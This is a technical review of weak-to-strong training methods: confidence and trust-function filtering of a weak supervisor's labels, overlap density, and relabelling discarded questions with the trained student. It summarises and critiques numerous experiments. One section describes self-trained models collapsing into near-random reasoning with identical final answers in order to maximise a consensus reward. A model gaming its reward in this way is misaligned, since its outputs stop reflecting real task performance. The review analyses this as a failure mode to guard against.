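An experiment on artificial data gives clearer evidence of where the gains occur. The training set had 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples, and the researchers added overlap examples five at a time. The supervisor had no access to the hard features. As overlap increased, the student's largest gains over its supervisor were on hard-only test examples. On easy-only test examples, the student started out worse than the supervisor because of the noisy labels and gradually caught up. The student can therefore learn a hard pattern without reliable labels on examples that contain only that pattern, at least when the data fits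 the model's assumptions.

### Choosing where to collect data

Shin and colleagues also use overlap density to decide where to collect more unlabelled questions. Their method first takes one batch from each source and estimates its overlap density. In each later round, it takes a batch from the source with the highest value of

estimated overlap density + √( 2 ln T / n )

T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of batches already taken from that source. The square root gives priority to sources the method has rarely tried, because their estimates are the least certain.

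In the main test, the researchers divided each training set into two sources, one with 90% detected overlap and one with 10%, and ran 25 rounds. If the estimates were exact, the formula would take about 21 of the 25 batches from the 90% source, while random choice would take about half. On Amazon product reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on the selected data did better on average over 20 repetitions than students trained on randomly chosen data. Shin and colleagues don't expect this result on every dataset, because some have little overlap or overlap that is hard to detect.

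The test shows that the detected examples can be useful, but it doesn't check the detection independently, because the same detector created the two sources and then chose between them. The gap between 90% and 10% is also probably larger than most developers would find between real sources. In a test on artificial data, where the true overlap was known, the method found the best of five sources, which had 80% overlap while the others had between 5% and 20%.

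### What confidence alone misses

A confidence filter carries out only the first of the two detection steps. It can drop hard-only examples, but it can't tell overlap examples from easy-only ones. An invented pool of 10,000 questions shows why this matters:

| | Original pool | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Overlap | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
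| Hard-only | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap density | 20% | 29% | 7% |

The moderate filter removes every hard-only question, but in this model the student loses little, because those questions had unreliable labels and the overlap questions contain the same hard pattern. The strict filter may produce cleaner labels, but it leaves only a tenth of the overlap questions. As the threshold rises, a student could therefore do better at first and then worse. Shi and colleagues found this pattern on MATH.

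The strict filter in this example assumes that the supervisor is less confident when a hard pattern is present. In Shin and colleagues' simplified model, the supervisor can't detect hard patterns, so it would be equally confident about both kinds of question. A filter that kept 3,000 of the remaining 7,000 questions would retain about 860 overlap questions, and overlap density would stay at 29%. With real models, the strict filter's assumption seems more likely to hold for many tasks. A long algebra problem with one familiar step gives a weak supervisor a place to start, but also more chances to make a mistake.

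Overlap density also suggests that a training set's average difficulty doesn't fully measure how much filtering limits what the student can learn. The student can still learn hard patterns from an easier set if enough of its questions contain them, and may learn little from a set with many hard questions if most of their labels are wrong. Among questions with similar confidence, a filter could favor those that most resemble the discarded ones. This would use the discarded questions to identify what the student still needs to learn, without requiring correct answers to any of them.

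## Experiments in which filtered, easier data matched correct labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared training on correct labels with training on weak labels filtered by trust functions, small networks that predict which weak labels are right. Of 21 comparisons, correct labels did significantly better in seven, filtered weak labels did significantly better in five, and the other nine showed no significant difference. The filter favoured easier questions in mathematics and chess, where the researchers checked difficulty. These results suggest that losing hard questions does not always hurt the student.

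### A fixed number of examples

Unlike in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where a stricter threshold also meant a smaller training set, every method within each experiment kept the same number of examples. The students trained on correct labels got that many too. No student trained on the whole pool, so the results show which examples are worth keeping but not whether discarding the rest helped.

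The student learned differently in each task:

- For multiple-choice questions, it trained on the supervisor's chosen answers.
- For mathematics, it trained by reinforcement learning. It wrote several solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those whose final answer matched the weak label. In the main experiments, the problems came from Omni-MATH and the test was AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.
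- For chess, it trained on 50,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each labelled with a single move.

These are some of the results:

| Task and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Trust-filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
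| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| AIME, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The multiple-choice averages probably overstate the trust function's benefit. For OLMo2 13B, about four fifths of its lead over random selection comes from OpenBookQA, where the function may have seen some of the questions in training. SciQ and SocialIQA are more reliable tests. On those two, accuracy averaged over all eight students was 73.6% with randomly selected weak labels, 74.8% with trust filtering and 74.9% with correct labels. Filtering closed nearly the whole gap, but the gap was only 1.3 points. Ranking labels by the supervisor's own probabilities, a much simpler method, gave 74.6% when the supervisor was first shown five example questions with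 answers. The researchers report no difficulty figures for these questions, so the results have little bearing on distribution shift.

In the mathematics experiments, with Qwen3 1.7B as the supervisor, the filter kept 416 of 2,749 problems. The two hardest of five difficulty bands fell from 67% of the pool to 12% of the retained set, while the easiest band rose from 12% to 57%. The students still scored within a point of those trained on correct labels, on a test where the supervisor scored 4.3%.

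Random selection also did well on AIME. One reason may be that the researchers took more problems from the difficulty bands in which the supervisor was more accurate, which made the "random" labels better than those in a plain random sample. Another may be that the students were Qwen models, which earlier research had found can improve at mathematics even when the rewards have little to do with the right answers. The experiment with Llama 3.1 as the student and Gemma 3 1B as the supervisor avoids this second problem because neither is a Qwen model. Random and confidence-selected labels left the Llama student worse than before training, while trust-filtered labels raised its score by 5.3 points, almost as much as the 6.0 points from correct labels.

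### Separating difficulty from label accuracy in chess

Chess gives the most detailed evidence because every Lichess puzzle has a difficulty rating. The supervisor, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 6.9% after brief training on 10,000 labelled puzzles. Untrained students scored 0% because they often failed to write a valid move. The 14B student scored 38.1% after training on random weak labels, but much of that score probably reflects chess knowledge from its original training.

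The puzzles that passed the trust filter had lower ratings, on average, than those chosen at random or by confidence. About 95% of their labels matched the dataset's. To find out why the filtered set worked so well, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built two more sets. One contained weakly labeled random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. The other contained the filtered puzzles with the dataset's labels in place of the weak ones.

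| Training set (50,000 puzzles) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles with the filter's mix of ratings, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Most confident weak labels | 23.0% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, dataset labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
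| Random puzzles, dataset labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

For the 14B student, changing only the mix of ratings lowered the score from 38.1% to 35.9%. The researchers describe the two sets' label accuracy as comparable. If anything, the easier set should have had more correct labels, which would have raised its score. The filtered set scored 8.2 points higher than the matched set. Both had the same mix of ratings, so the difference must come from more accurate labels and from which puzzles the filter picked at each rating.

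The choice of puzzles seems to matter a good deal. When both training sets used the dataset's labels, the 14B student scored 43.6% after training on the filtered puzzles and 39.9% after training on random ones. Label errors can't explain this 3.7-point difference. Replacing weak labels with correct ones on random puzzles raised the student's score by only 1.8 points.

This doesn't completely rule out difficulty as the cause. The easier mix in the matched set didn't help the 14B student, but many of that set's weak labels were wrong. An easier mix might still help when the labels are correct. Training on correctly labeled random puzzles with the filter's mix of ratings would test this, but the researchers don't report such a run.

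Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students but not the 8B student, which lost a point from matching the ratings. The 1.7B student gained 2.7 points, most of the 3.3-point advantage that filtering had over random selection. The 4B student also gained 2.7 points, but that was only about a third of its 8.4-point advantage.

The 14B student is also the most favourable case for the filter. When all labels came from the dataset, filtered puzzles beat random ones for the 1.7B and 14B students but did slightly worse for the 4B and 8B students. Differences of a point or two may not be reliable, because the significance tests account for the random choice of test puzzles but not for variation between training runs. In a separate comparison, doubling the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles lowered the score in three of four cases, once by 2.4 points.

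Replacing the supervisor's labels on the filtered puzzles with the dataset's changed fewer than 5% of the labels, yet every student did slightly worse. One possible reason is that some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves were good. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, often rated them above the dataset's moves.

The researchers also suggest that filtered examples pull the student in more consistent directions. For each example, they computed a gradient, which shows how the student's internal representation would have to change to fit the label better. The gradients of filtered examples lay closer to a few shared directions than those of other examples. This consistency might make learning steadier, but a set of near-identical puzzles would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't explain better scores on new puzzles.

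### A larger gap with OLMo2

Filtering left a wide gap when the models came from the OLMo2 family. With OLMo2 1B as the supervisor, the students scored as follows on chess:

| Training set | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 34.7% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Trust-filtered weak labels | 37.4% | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Correct labels | 37.7% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

About 93% of the filtered labels were correct, nearly as many as with Qwen3. A harmful distribution shift could produce this pattern if the larger students were able to learn from hard puzzles that the filtered set mostly lacked. The remaining label errors could also explain it, particularly if they were easy to copy. The researchers report the difficulty-matched and relabelled comparisons only for Qwen3, so the cause is unclear.

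The method is also limited by its need for correct answers. In chess, the trust function learned from labelled puzzles in the same database as the student's puzzles, so someone who had those labels could have trained the student on them directly. The Qwen3 4B student scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 correct labels, compared with 35.4% after training on 50,000 filtered weak labels. A trust function is more useful when correct answers are available only for an easier dataset, as in the main mathematics experiments, where it learned from MATH.

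### A chain of students

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student as the supervisor for the next larger one. Qwen3 0.6B labelled puzzles for the 1.7B model, which labelled puzzles for the 4B model, and so on up to 14B. A trust function filtered the labels at each step. The 14B model scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B model.

About half of that improvement came from having a larger supervisor. When the 14B student learned from the 8B model without the earlier steps, it scored 46.1%. A chain that trained on random weak labels reached only 39.1%, so filtering was essential. But a trust function reads the internal states of one particular supervisor, so every step of the chain needed questions with known answers. The researchers don't report the ratings of the puzzles selected later in the chain, so it is unclear whether better supervisors brought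 harder puzzles back into the training set.

### Learning hard tasks from easy examples

Earlier research had already found that easy examples can prepare a model for hard questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correctly labelled examples that were either easy or hard and tested them on hard questions. They summarised the results in a measure similar to PGR:

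supervision gap recovered = (score with easy examples − untrained score) / (score with hard examples − untrained score)

For Llama 2 70B, the figure was usually between 70% and 100% on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

Hase and colleagues also tested a trade-off similar to the one in confidence filtering. They gave hard examples twice the label error rate of easy ones and measured accuracy on hard college-level and high-school science questions. Training on easy examples gave higher accuracy once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

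These experiments used very little data, either about ten examples in the prompt or 160 for training. Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples draw out knowledge a model already has, and don't claim they teach entirely new skills. The effect weakened as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level questions, the recovered share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

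Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. The researchers split each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training group and helped less as the difference grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

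The two studies differ partly in what they count as hard. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these have little relation to what is hard for models. A set of questions that is hard for people may therefore include many that are easy for a model. Confidence filters drop questions that are hard for a model, so Kordi and colleagues' model-based measure is closer to the shift that filtering causes. However, training on a single tenth of the difficulty range is more extreme than most filtering.

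Results from reinforcement learning conflict too. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on different tenths of GSM8K with correct answers. The hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points and the easiest by 3 to 15. Their training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. This matters less for a model that starts out weak. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gained 40 points from the hardest tenth and 37 from the easiest.

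Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that training on hard problems could hurt small models' performance. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH. The 1.5B model solved 14.9% of Level 5 problems after training on Levels 1 to 3 only, and 12.5% after training on all five levels. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full set, so the gain didn't come from using fewer problems. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models of 70 billion parameters or more. That would fit the chess results, where an easier mix helped only the smaller students, and perhaps also the decline Shi and colleagues saw in their 70B student.

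Other recent experiments also support keeping a range of difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easier problems did not generalize well to harder ones, and that training on Levels 4 and 5 gave the best results on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied models that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own answers. Students trained on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

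Whether training on easy examples improves performance on hard ones may also depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that it did with several methods, but not with plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers.

### Why strict filtering hurt in one MATH experiment and not another

The Llama 3.1 experiment most closely matches the one in which Shi and colleagues saw accuracy collapse on MATH. Both used MATH problems for training and the same 500-question test. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, the trust filter kept 500 of about 7,500 problems, and the student finished 7.6 points above its supervisor. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the Llama student finished 1.2 points below its supervisor at the strictest self-consistency threshold.

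The length of training could explain much of the difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student on their 500 problems 20 times over, for a total of 60 to 80 updates. With Shi and colleagues' settings, 500 problems would give only about eight updates.

The students also learned different things from the labels. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the student learned to reproduce the supervisor's full solutions. The Llama 3.1 student wrote its own solutions and used the weak label only to check the final answer, so it couldn't pick up the supervisor's faulty reasoning directly. It had also been trained to follow instructions and could solve 46% of the test problems at the start. The filters differed too, since the trust function had learned from labelled GSM8K problems.

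Finally, the Llama 3.1 student had an easier target to match. It nearly matched a student trained on 500 correct labels, whereas Shi and colleagues trained their strong ceiling on correct labels for the whole pool. With correct labels for all 7,500 problems, the Llama 3.1 student might have scored well above 51.7%, and the difference would show how much the discarded 93% of problems could have improved it.

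## Relabelling the discarded questions with the trained student

A student trained on filtered labels may be able to answer questions its supervisor could not, so the discarded questions can be put back into training with the student's answers as labels. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of relabelling on the same models and datasets they had used to study the filter. Their best students improved slightly, but their full results are more mixed. Research on models that learn from their own answers gives further reasons for caution.

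### The procedure

The method trains the strong model twice, with a filter before each round of training.

1. The researchers filter the weak supervisor's labels by self-consistency, which gives a retained set and a discarded set.
2. The researchers fine-tune the strong model on the retained set.
3. The trained student writes several solutions to each discarded question.
4. The researchers keep the student's most common answer if it reaches a second self-consistency threshold. They also drop responses that have no valid final answer or skip the step-by-step reasoning.
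5. They merge these answers with the retained set and fine-tune a new copy of the original strong model on the result.

The fifth step starts again from the original model, so the first student's mistakes can reach the final student only through the training data. The third step depends on coverage expansion, because the student has to be right on kinds of questions for which it had few or no labels. A student could beat its supervisor on the whole test mainly by doing better on easier questions. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the student's new labels were correct.

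The invented pool of 3,000 questions from earlier shows what relabelling can restore. Suppose the student's confident answers bring back 150 easy, 400 medium and 200 hard questions:

| Difficulty | Original pool | Retained at first | Returned | Final training set | Share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 800 | 150 | 950 | 50% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 37% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 13% |
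| All | 3,000 | 1,150 | 750 | 1,900 | 100% |

Coverage rises from 38% to 63%, and the share of hard questions in the training set rises from 4% to 13%. However, hard questions made up 33% of the original pool, and 750 of them are still missing from the training set.

Relabelling can also lower purity. If the student correctly labels 90% of the easy questions that are added back, 80% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones, 575 of its 750 labels are correct, and purity across the whole training set falls from 89% to 84%. This may still be worthwhile, because only about 348 of the supervisor's labels for these 750 questions would be correct, at the average accuracy of the discarded labels in each difficulty group.

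### The best results

The best student from each stage scored as follows:

| Student and test | No filter | Filtered labels only | With relabelling | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 75.20% | 80.28% | 81.50% | 80.36% |
| Llama, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.39% | 71.11% | 72.94% | 75.66% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Relabelling added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, while the first filter added between 4.4 and 8.7. On the 500-question MATH test, the gains from relabelling are four problems for Llama and three for DeepSeek, well within sampling error. On GSM8K they are 16 and 24 questions out of 1,319, or about one standard error each if the students trained with and without relabelling make independent mistakes. Comparing those students question by question could detect smaller differences, but Shi and colleagues report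 only total scores.

Relabelling restored some of the lost difficulty and variety. Shi and colleagues plotted the mix of MATH questions after a first filter at 70% and a range of second thresholds, and they describe the result as close to the original. Average difficulty rose, but the values on their chart range from about 2.85 to about 3.2, compared with 3.48 in the original pool, so at most a little over half of the lost difficulty came back. Some smaller topics also recovered, though counting and probability apparently stayed below its original share of 10.79%.

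A lower second threshold brings back more of the discarded questions, but it did not reliably produce a better student. With the first threshold at 70%, the Llama student scored 34.4% on MATH before relabelling. After relabelling, it scored 32.2% with a second threshold of 60%, 32.4% with 70%, and 35.2% with 80%. Wrong labels may have outweighed the benefit of the extra questions at 60% and 70%, but these scores differ by at most 15 problems, so the pattern could be chance.

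The gains were even smaller on the three classification tasks. On SciQ, relabelling raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 87.7% to 87.9% and the 14-billion-parameter one from 89.4% to 89.7%. The paper's text gives the larger student's second-stage gain as 8.3 points of performance gap recovered (PGR), but its table gives 3.1. On PAWS, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.3. On the ETHICS justice questions, the 14-billion-parameter student did best after the first stage alone, and relabelling lowered its score from 78.5% to 77.8%.

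### How often relabelling helped

Shi and colleagues tried 60 combinations of first and second thresholds in their main mathematics experiments. Relabelling improved on the first-stage student in 40 of them:

| Student and test | Combinations | Better than first stage | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 16 | 16 | +0.8 points |
| Llama, MATH | 15 | 4 | −1.0 points |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 12 | +1.0 points |
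| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 8 | +0.1 points |
| All | 60 | 40 | +0.2 points |

The 16 successes for Llama on GSM8K are less conclusive than they look because they build on only four first-stage students. If one of those students scored low by chance, every result compared with it would look like an improvement.

Shi and colleagues' claim that relabelling consistently improved performance across all thresholds is true only if one takes the best second threshold for each first one. Choosing the best of several results can produce a gain by chance. If five students are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.7 points above their true level, which is more than the gain for Llama on MATH.

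As in the first stage, the headline results come from the thresholds with the highest test scores, and Shi and colleagues mention no validation set. Someone choosing the thresholds in advance might have used 70% at both stages, as it was usually the best first-stage value. Compared with the first stage at 70%, Llama would have gained 0.1 points on GSM8K and lost 2.0 on MATH, while DeepSeek would have gained 1.8 on GSM8K. DeepSeek's MATH results don't include this combination.

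The experiments also don't test relabelling where the first stage leaves the most to repair. The Llama student trained at the 100% threshold scored below its supervisor on MATH, but the researchers tried no second stage after any first threshold above 80%. The closest case they tested is DeepSeek on MATH with a first threshold of 50%, where the student scored 3.6 points lower than with a threshold of 30%. All four second thresholds improved on that lower score, by an average of 2.2 points.

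### The 5,000-question test

Shi and colleagues retested some of the DeepSeek students on 5,000 MATH questions, where the sampling error is about a third as large. The students scored:

| First threshold | First stage only | Second threshold 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.96% | 21.30% | 20.90% | 19.48% | not tested |
| 40% | 17.58% | 19.62% | 19.46% | 17.62% | not tested |
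| 50% | 16.84% | 19.98% | 20.50% | 18.80% | 18.38% |

Nine of the ten relabelled students beat the first-stage student they built on, though one did so by only two questions. After the 50% filter, the two best second thresholds added 3.1 and 3.7 points, each at least four standard errors. This is the strongest evidence that relabelling can make up for a first filter that is too strict. However, a better first threshold would have achieved nearly as much. The student trained with a 30% filter and no relabelling reached 19.96%, which is 1.3 points, or a little under two standard errors, below the best relabelled student.

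On the larger test, PGR fell for nine of the ten relabelled students, and only three stayed above 100%, down from six on the small test. The student with the highest PGR on the small test saw it drop from 126.8% to 107.2%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values to the supervisor's score, which fell from 11.4% to 9.3%. This can't be the whole explanation, because a lower supervisor score raises PGR for any student below the ceiling. The ceiling also rose from 19.6% to 20.1%, and most of the students scored slightly lower than before.

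A PGR of 107% here means that a student scored 20.9% when the ceiling was 20.1%, not that it learned everything correct labels could have taught it. The ceiling may be low because fine-tuning on correct solutions was an inefficient way to bring out what the strong model knew. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) reported this problem with Llama 3 70B, the model used for the Llama results. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, examples in the prompt brought out most of the model's ability, while fine-tuning helped little or made it worse. A student that learned from another model's solutions could therefore score above the ceiling and still fall well short of what the strong model can do.

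It is unclear which 5,000 questions made up the larger test, and some may also have been used for training. MATH has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Shi and colleagues took their 6,000 training questions from Yang and colleagues, who set aside 500 problems for testing and split the other 12,000 in half. Those 12,000 must include 4,500 of the original test problems. If the split was random and the larger test was the original one, about 2,250 of its questions were also among the 6,000 used for training. Shi and colleagues call the larger test untrained, so they may have avoided this, but they don't explain how. Any overlap probably had little effect on the ceiling, since that model would have trained on correct solutions to the shared questions and still scored only half a point higher than on the small test.

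### The second filter and a third round

To find out whether the second filter matters, Shi and colleagues also added all of the student's answers without checking their self-consistency. They did this for Llama on GSM8K:

| First threshold | First stage only | All student answers added | Filtered student answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99% | 78.31% | 79.37% to 80.89% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 78.84% | 80.28% to 81.50% |
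| 70% | 80.28% | 80.28% | 80.36% to 81.19% |
| 80% | 80.06% | 79.59% | 80.33% to 80.74% |

The last column gives the range over four values of the second threshold. Shi and colleagues compare the unfiltered student with only the best of the four, which exaggerates the filter's benefit. Even the worst filtered student did better than the unfiltered one in every row, by between one question and 1.4 points. Adding unfiltered answers never improved on the first stage. The effect could well be larger on MATH, where the first-stage student was wrong about two thirds of the time, but they didn't run this comparison there.

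In a third round, the newest student answered the questions that were still missing. Because of the cost, this round was run only for DeepSeek, starting from its best second-stage settings. Two of the six new students beat the second stage. On GSM8K, the best score rose from 72.94% to 73.77% at a threshold of 100%, with no gain at 80% or 90%. On MATH, it rose from 21.8% to 22.4% at 30% but fell at 40% and 50%. The gains amount to only 11 questions on GSM8K and 3 on MATH, and they came at the highest threshold tried on GSM8K but the lowest on MATH, so the results are little help in deciding how to run a third round.

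Yang and colleagues, who also had a strong model relabel questions over repeated rounds, warn that another round can lower performance if the data are poor or the model overfits. The chain of successive students in chess gained more from repetition, but each student was a larger model than the one before.

### Mistakes that pass the second filter

The second filter also shifts the distribution of questions. In the invented example, it returned 75% of the discarded easy questions, 57% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. The returned hard questions are those the student already answers consistently, so they may differ from the ones it most needs to learn.

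A more serious problem is that the student can be consistently wrong. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time. With ten samples and a threshold of 70%, that answer has an 88% chance of entering the training set. Drawing 100 samples would raise the chance to over 99%, because more samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the student gives that answer. The student may also have learned the mistake from its supervisor, in which case the second filter could let through an error that the first one had removed.

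Such errors are probably most common on the questions that relabelling is meant to recover. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

The filter also checks only the final answer, although the student learns from the whole solution. A correct answer reached through faulty steps would pass the filter. The reasoning in relabelled solutions is likely to matter, because when Shi and colleagues trained the GSM8K student on final answers alone, it scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

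### Models trained on their own majority answers

Most of the recent evidence on self-reinforcing errors comes from reinforcement learning that doesn't use known correct answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and training rewards those whose final answer matches the most common one. The model then writes new solutions, which determine the next reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how this affects a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training ran to its optimum before the model voted again, that probability would become

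p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer grows as fast as a right one.

To see this on individual questions, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence in the whole solution. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

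Over longer training, the feedback can destroy the model's performance. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for matching its own majority answers. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. On a difficult set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while agreement among the model's answers jumped. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer, which produced a consensus.

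He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward, and their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates. Not all models show the early improvement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn mathematics and science from rewards based on their own outputs, but Llama models could not without further preparation. They attribute the difference to how much relevant material each model had seen in its original training.

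### Why wrong majorities can cancel out

Training on wrong majority answers does less damage than the single-question analysis suggests, because all questions share the same model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that at practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, with the rest coming from the other questions in the batch. Updates from wrong labels largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, while updates from correct labels share a direction and add up.

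They tested this by measuring the cosine between the training update under different rewards and the update from correct answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reversing about 20% of the right-or-wrong marks at random left the cosine at 1, within error. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made it slightly negative. Majority-answer rewards had a cosine of 0.997, so their errors behaved like random ones.

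The experiment by He and colleagues offers some support. When they trained their model separately on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 updates and scored the most common of 64 answers to each MATH problem. Rewards based on correct answers still raised accuracy more, from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority rewards. The researchers also expect the cancelling to fail when a model has widespread misconceptions or sees the same questions repeatedly.

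A weak-to-strong student may well make the same error on many questions, because it has learned from a single supervisor, and Burns and colleagues found that students copy their supervisors' mistakes. If the supervisor misapplies a rule across many questions and the student learns to do the same, the wrong labels in the relabelled set will all bias training in the same direction.

### How far the warning applies to relabelling

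The collapse seen in reinforcement learning is unlikely after one round of relabelling. Shi and colleagues generate the labels once and keep them fixed while the final student trains, so the student can't raise its score by giving every question the same answer. They also restart from the original model and keep the supervisor's confident labels in the training set.

Two of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested resemble parts of this procedure. Taking majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model, instead of updating the answers during training, kept training stable with about the same accuracy. Training on only the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities also prevented a collapse over three passes through the data, but it has the same drawback as confidence filtering, which is that it shifts the distribution of training questions.

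Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed labels because, in their tests, labels from a fixed original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but gave the model much less of the useful update. The two groups used different Qwen models, and neither ran the supervised fine-tuning that Shi and colleagues used, so it is hard to tell which result applies to relabelling.

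The milder problem, that a model's agreement with itself is not an independent check on correctness, does apply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes this point about all consensus labels, including those from methods designed to catch wrong majority answers. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the weak supervisor's answers can provide some of that independent check. They trained a Llama 2 70B student on GSM8K questions to prefer confident answers to less common ones, without using the correct answers. When both answers in each pair came from the student, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 62.4%. When one of the two came from the weak supervisor, accuracy rose to 66.2%.

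Each further round of relabelling makes the procedure more like the feedback loop in reinforcement learning, because more of the labels come from earlier students. A small set of questions with known answers can show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, about 170, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same point as on their other tests. A similar sample of the discarded questions would show how accurate the student's confident answers are, and both thresholds could be set on that sample instead of on the test set.

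## Other ways to use low-confidence data

Relabelling brings back a discarded question with a new answer from the trained student. Other methods keep the question but lower the weight of its uncertain label, let the student overrule the label, or use the label only in the first stage of training. Quotas instead control which kinds of question a filter can remove.

### Lower weights for uncertain labels

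Guo and Yang tested re-weighting alongside their entropy filter. The supervisor again answers several versions of each question, but every answer stays in the training set with a weight:

weight of answer a = e^(p(a)/T) / Σ e^(p(b)/T)

Here p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a, and the sum runs over the different answers b to that question. T controls how strongly the weights favour common answers, and Guo and Yang set it to 0.2. With N versions of a question, the student's loss is

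loss = (1/N) × Σ weight × (−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

In the earlier example, five versions of a question produced the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. Each "5%" or "10%" gets a weight of 0.42, and the "2%" gets 0.16. If T were 1, the weights would be much closer, at 0.35 and 0.29.

Re-weighting also changes how much each question counts. If all five answers agree, each has a weight of 1 and the question has a total weight of 5. If all five differ, each has a weight of 0.2 and the total is 1. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the uncertain ones would supply a sixth of the total weight. The mix therefore still shifts towards questions that are easy for the supervisor, though none disappear. A mistake that the supervisor repeats in all five answers keeps its full weight.

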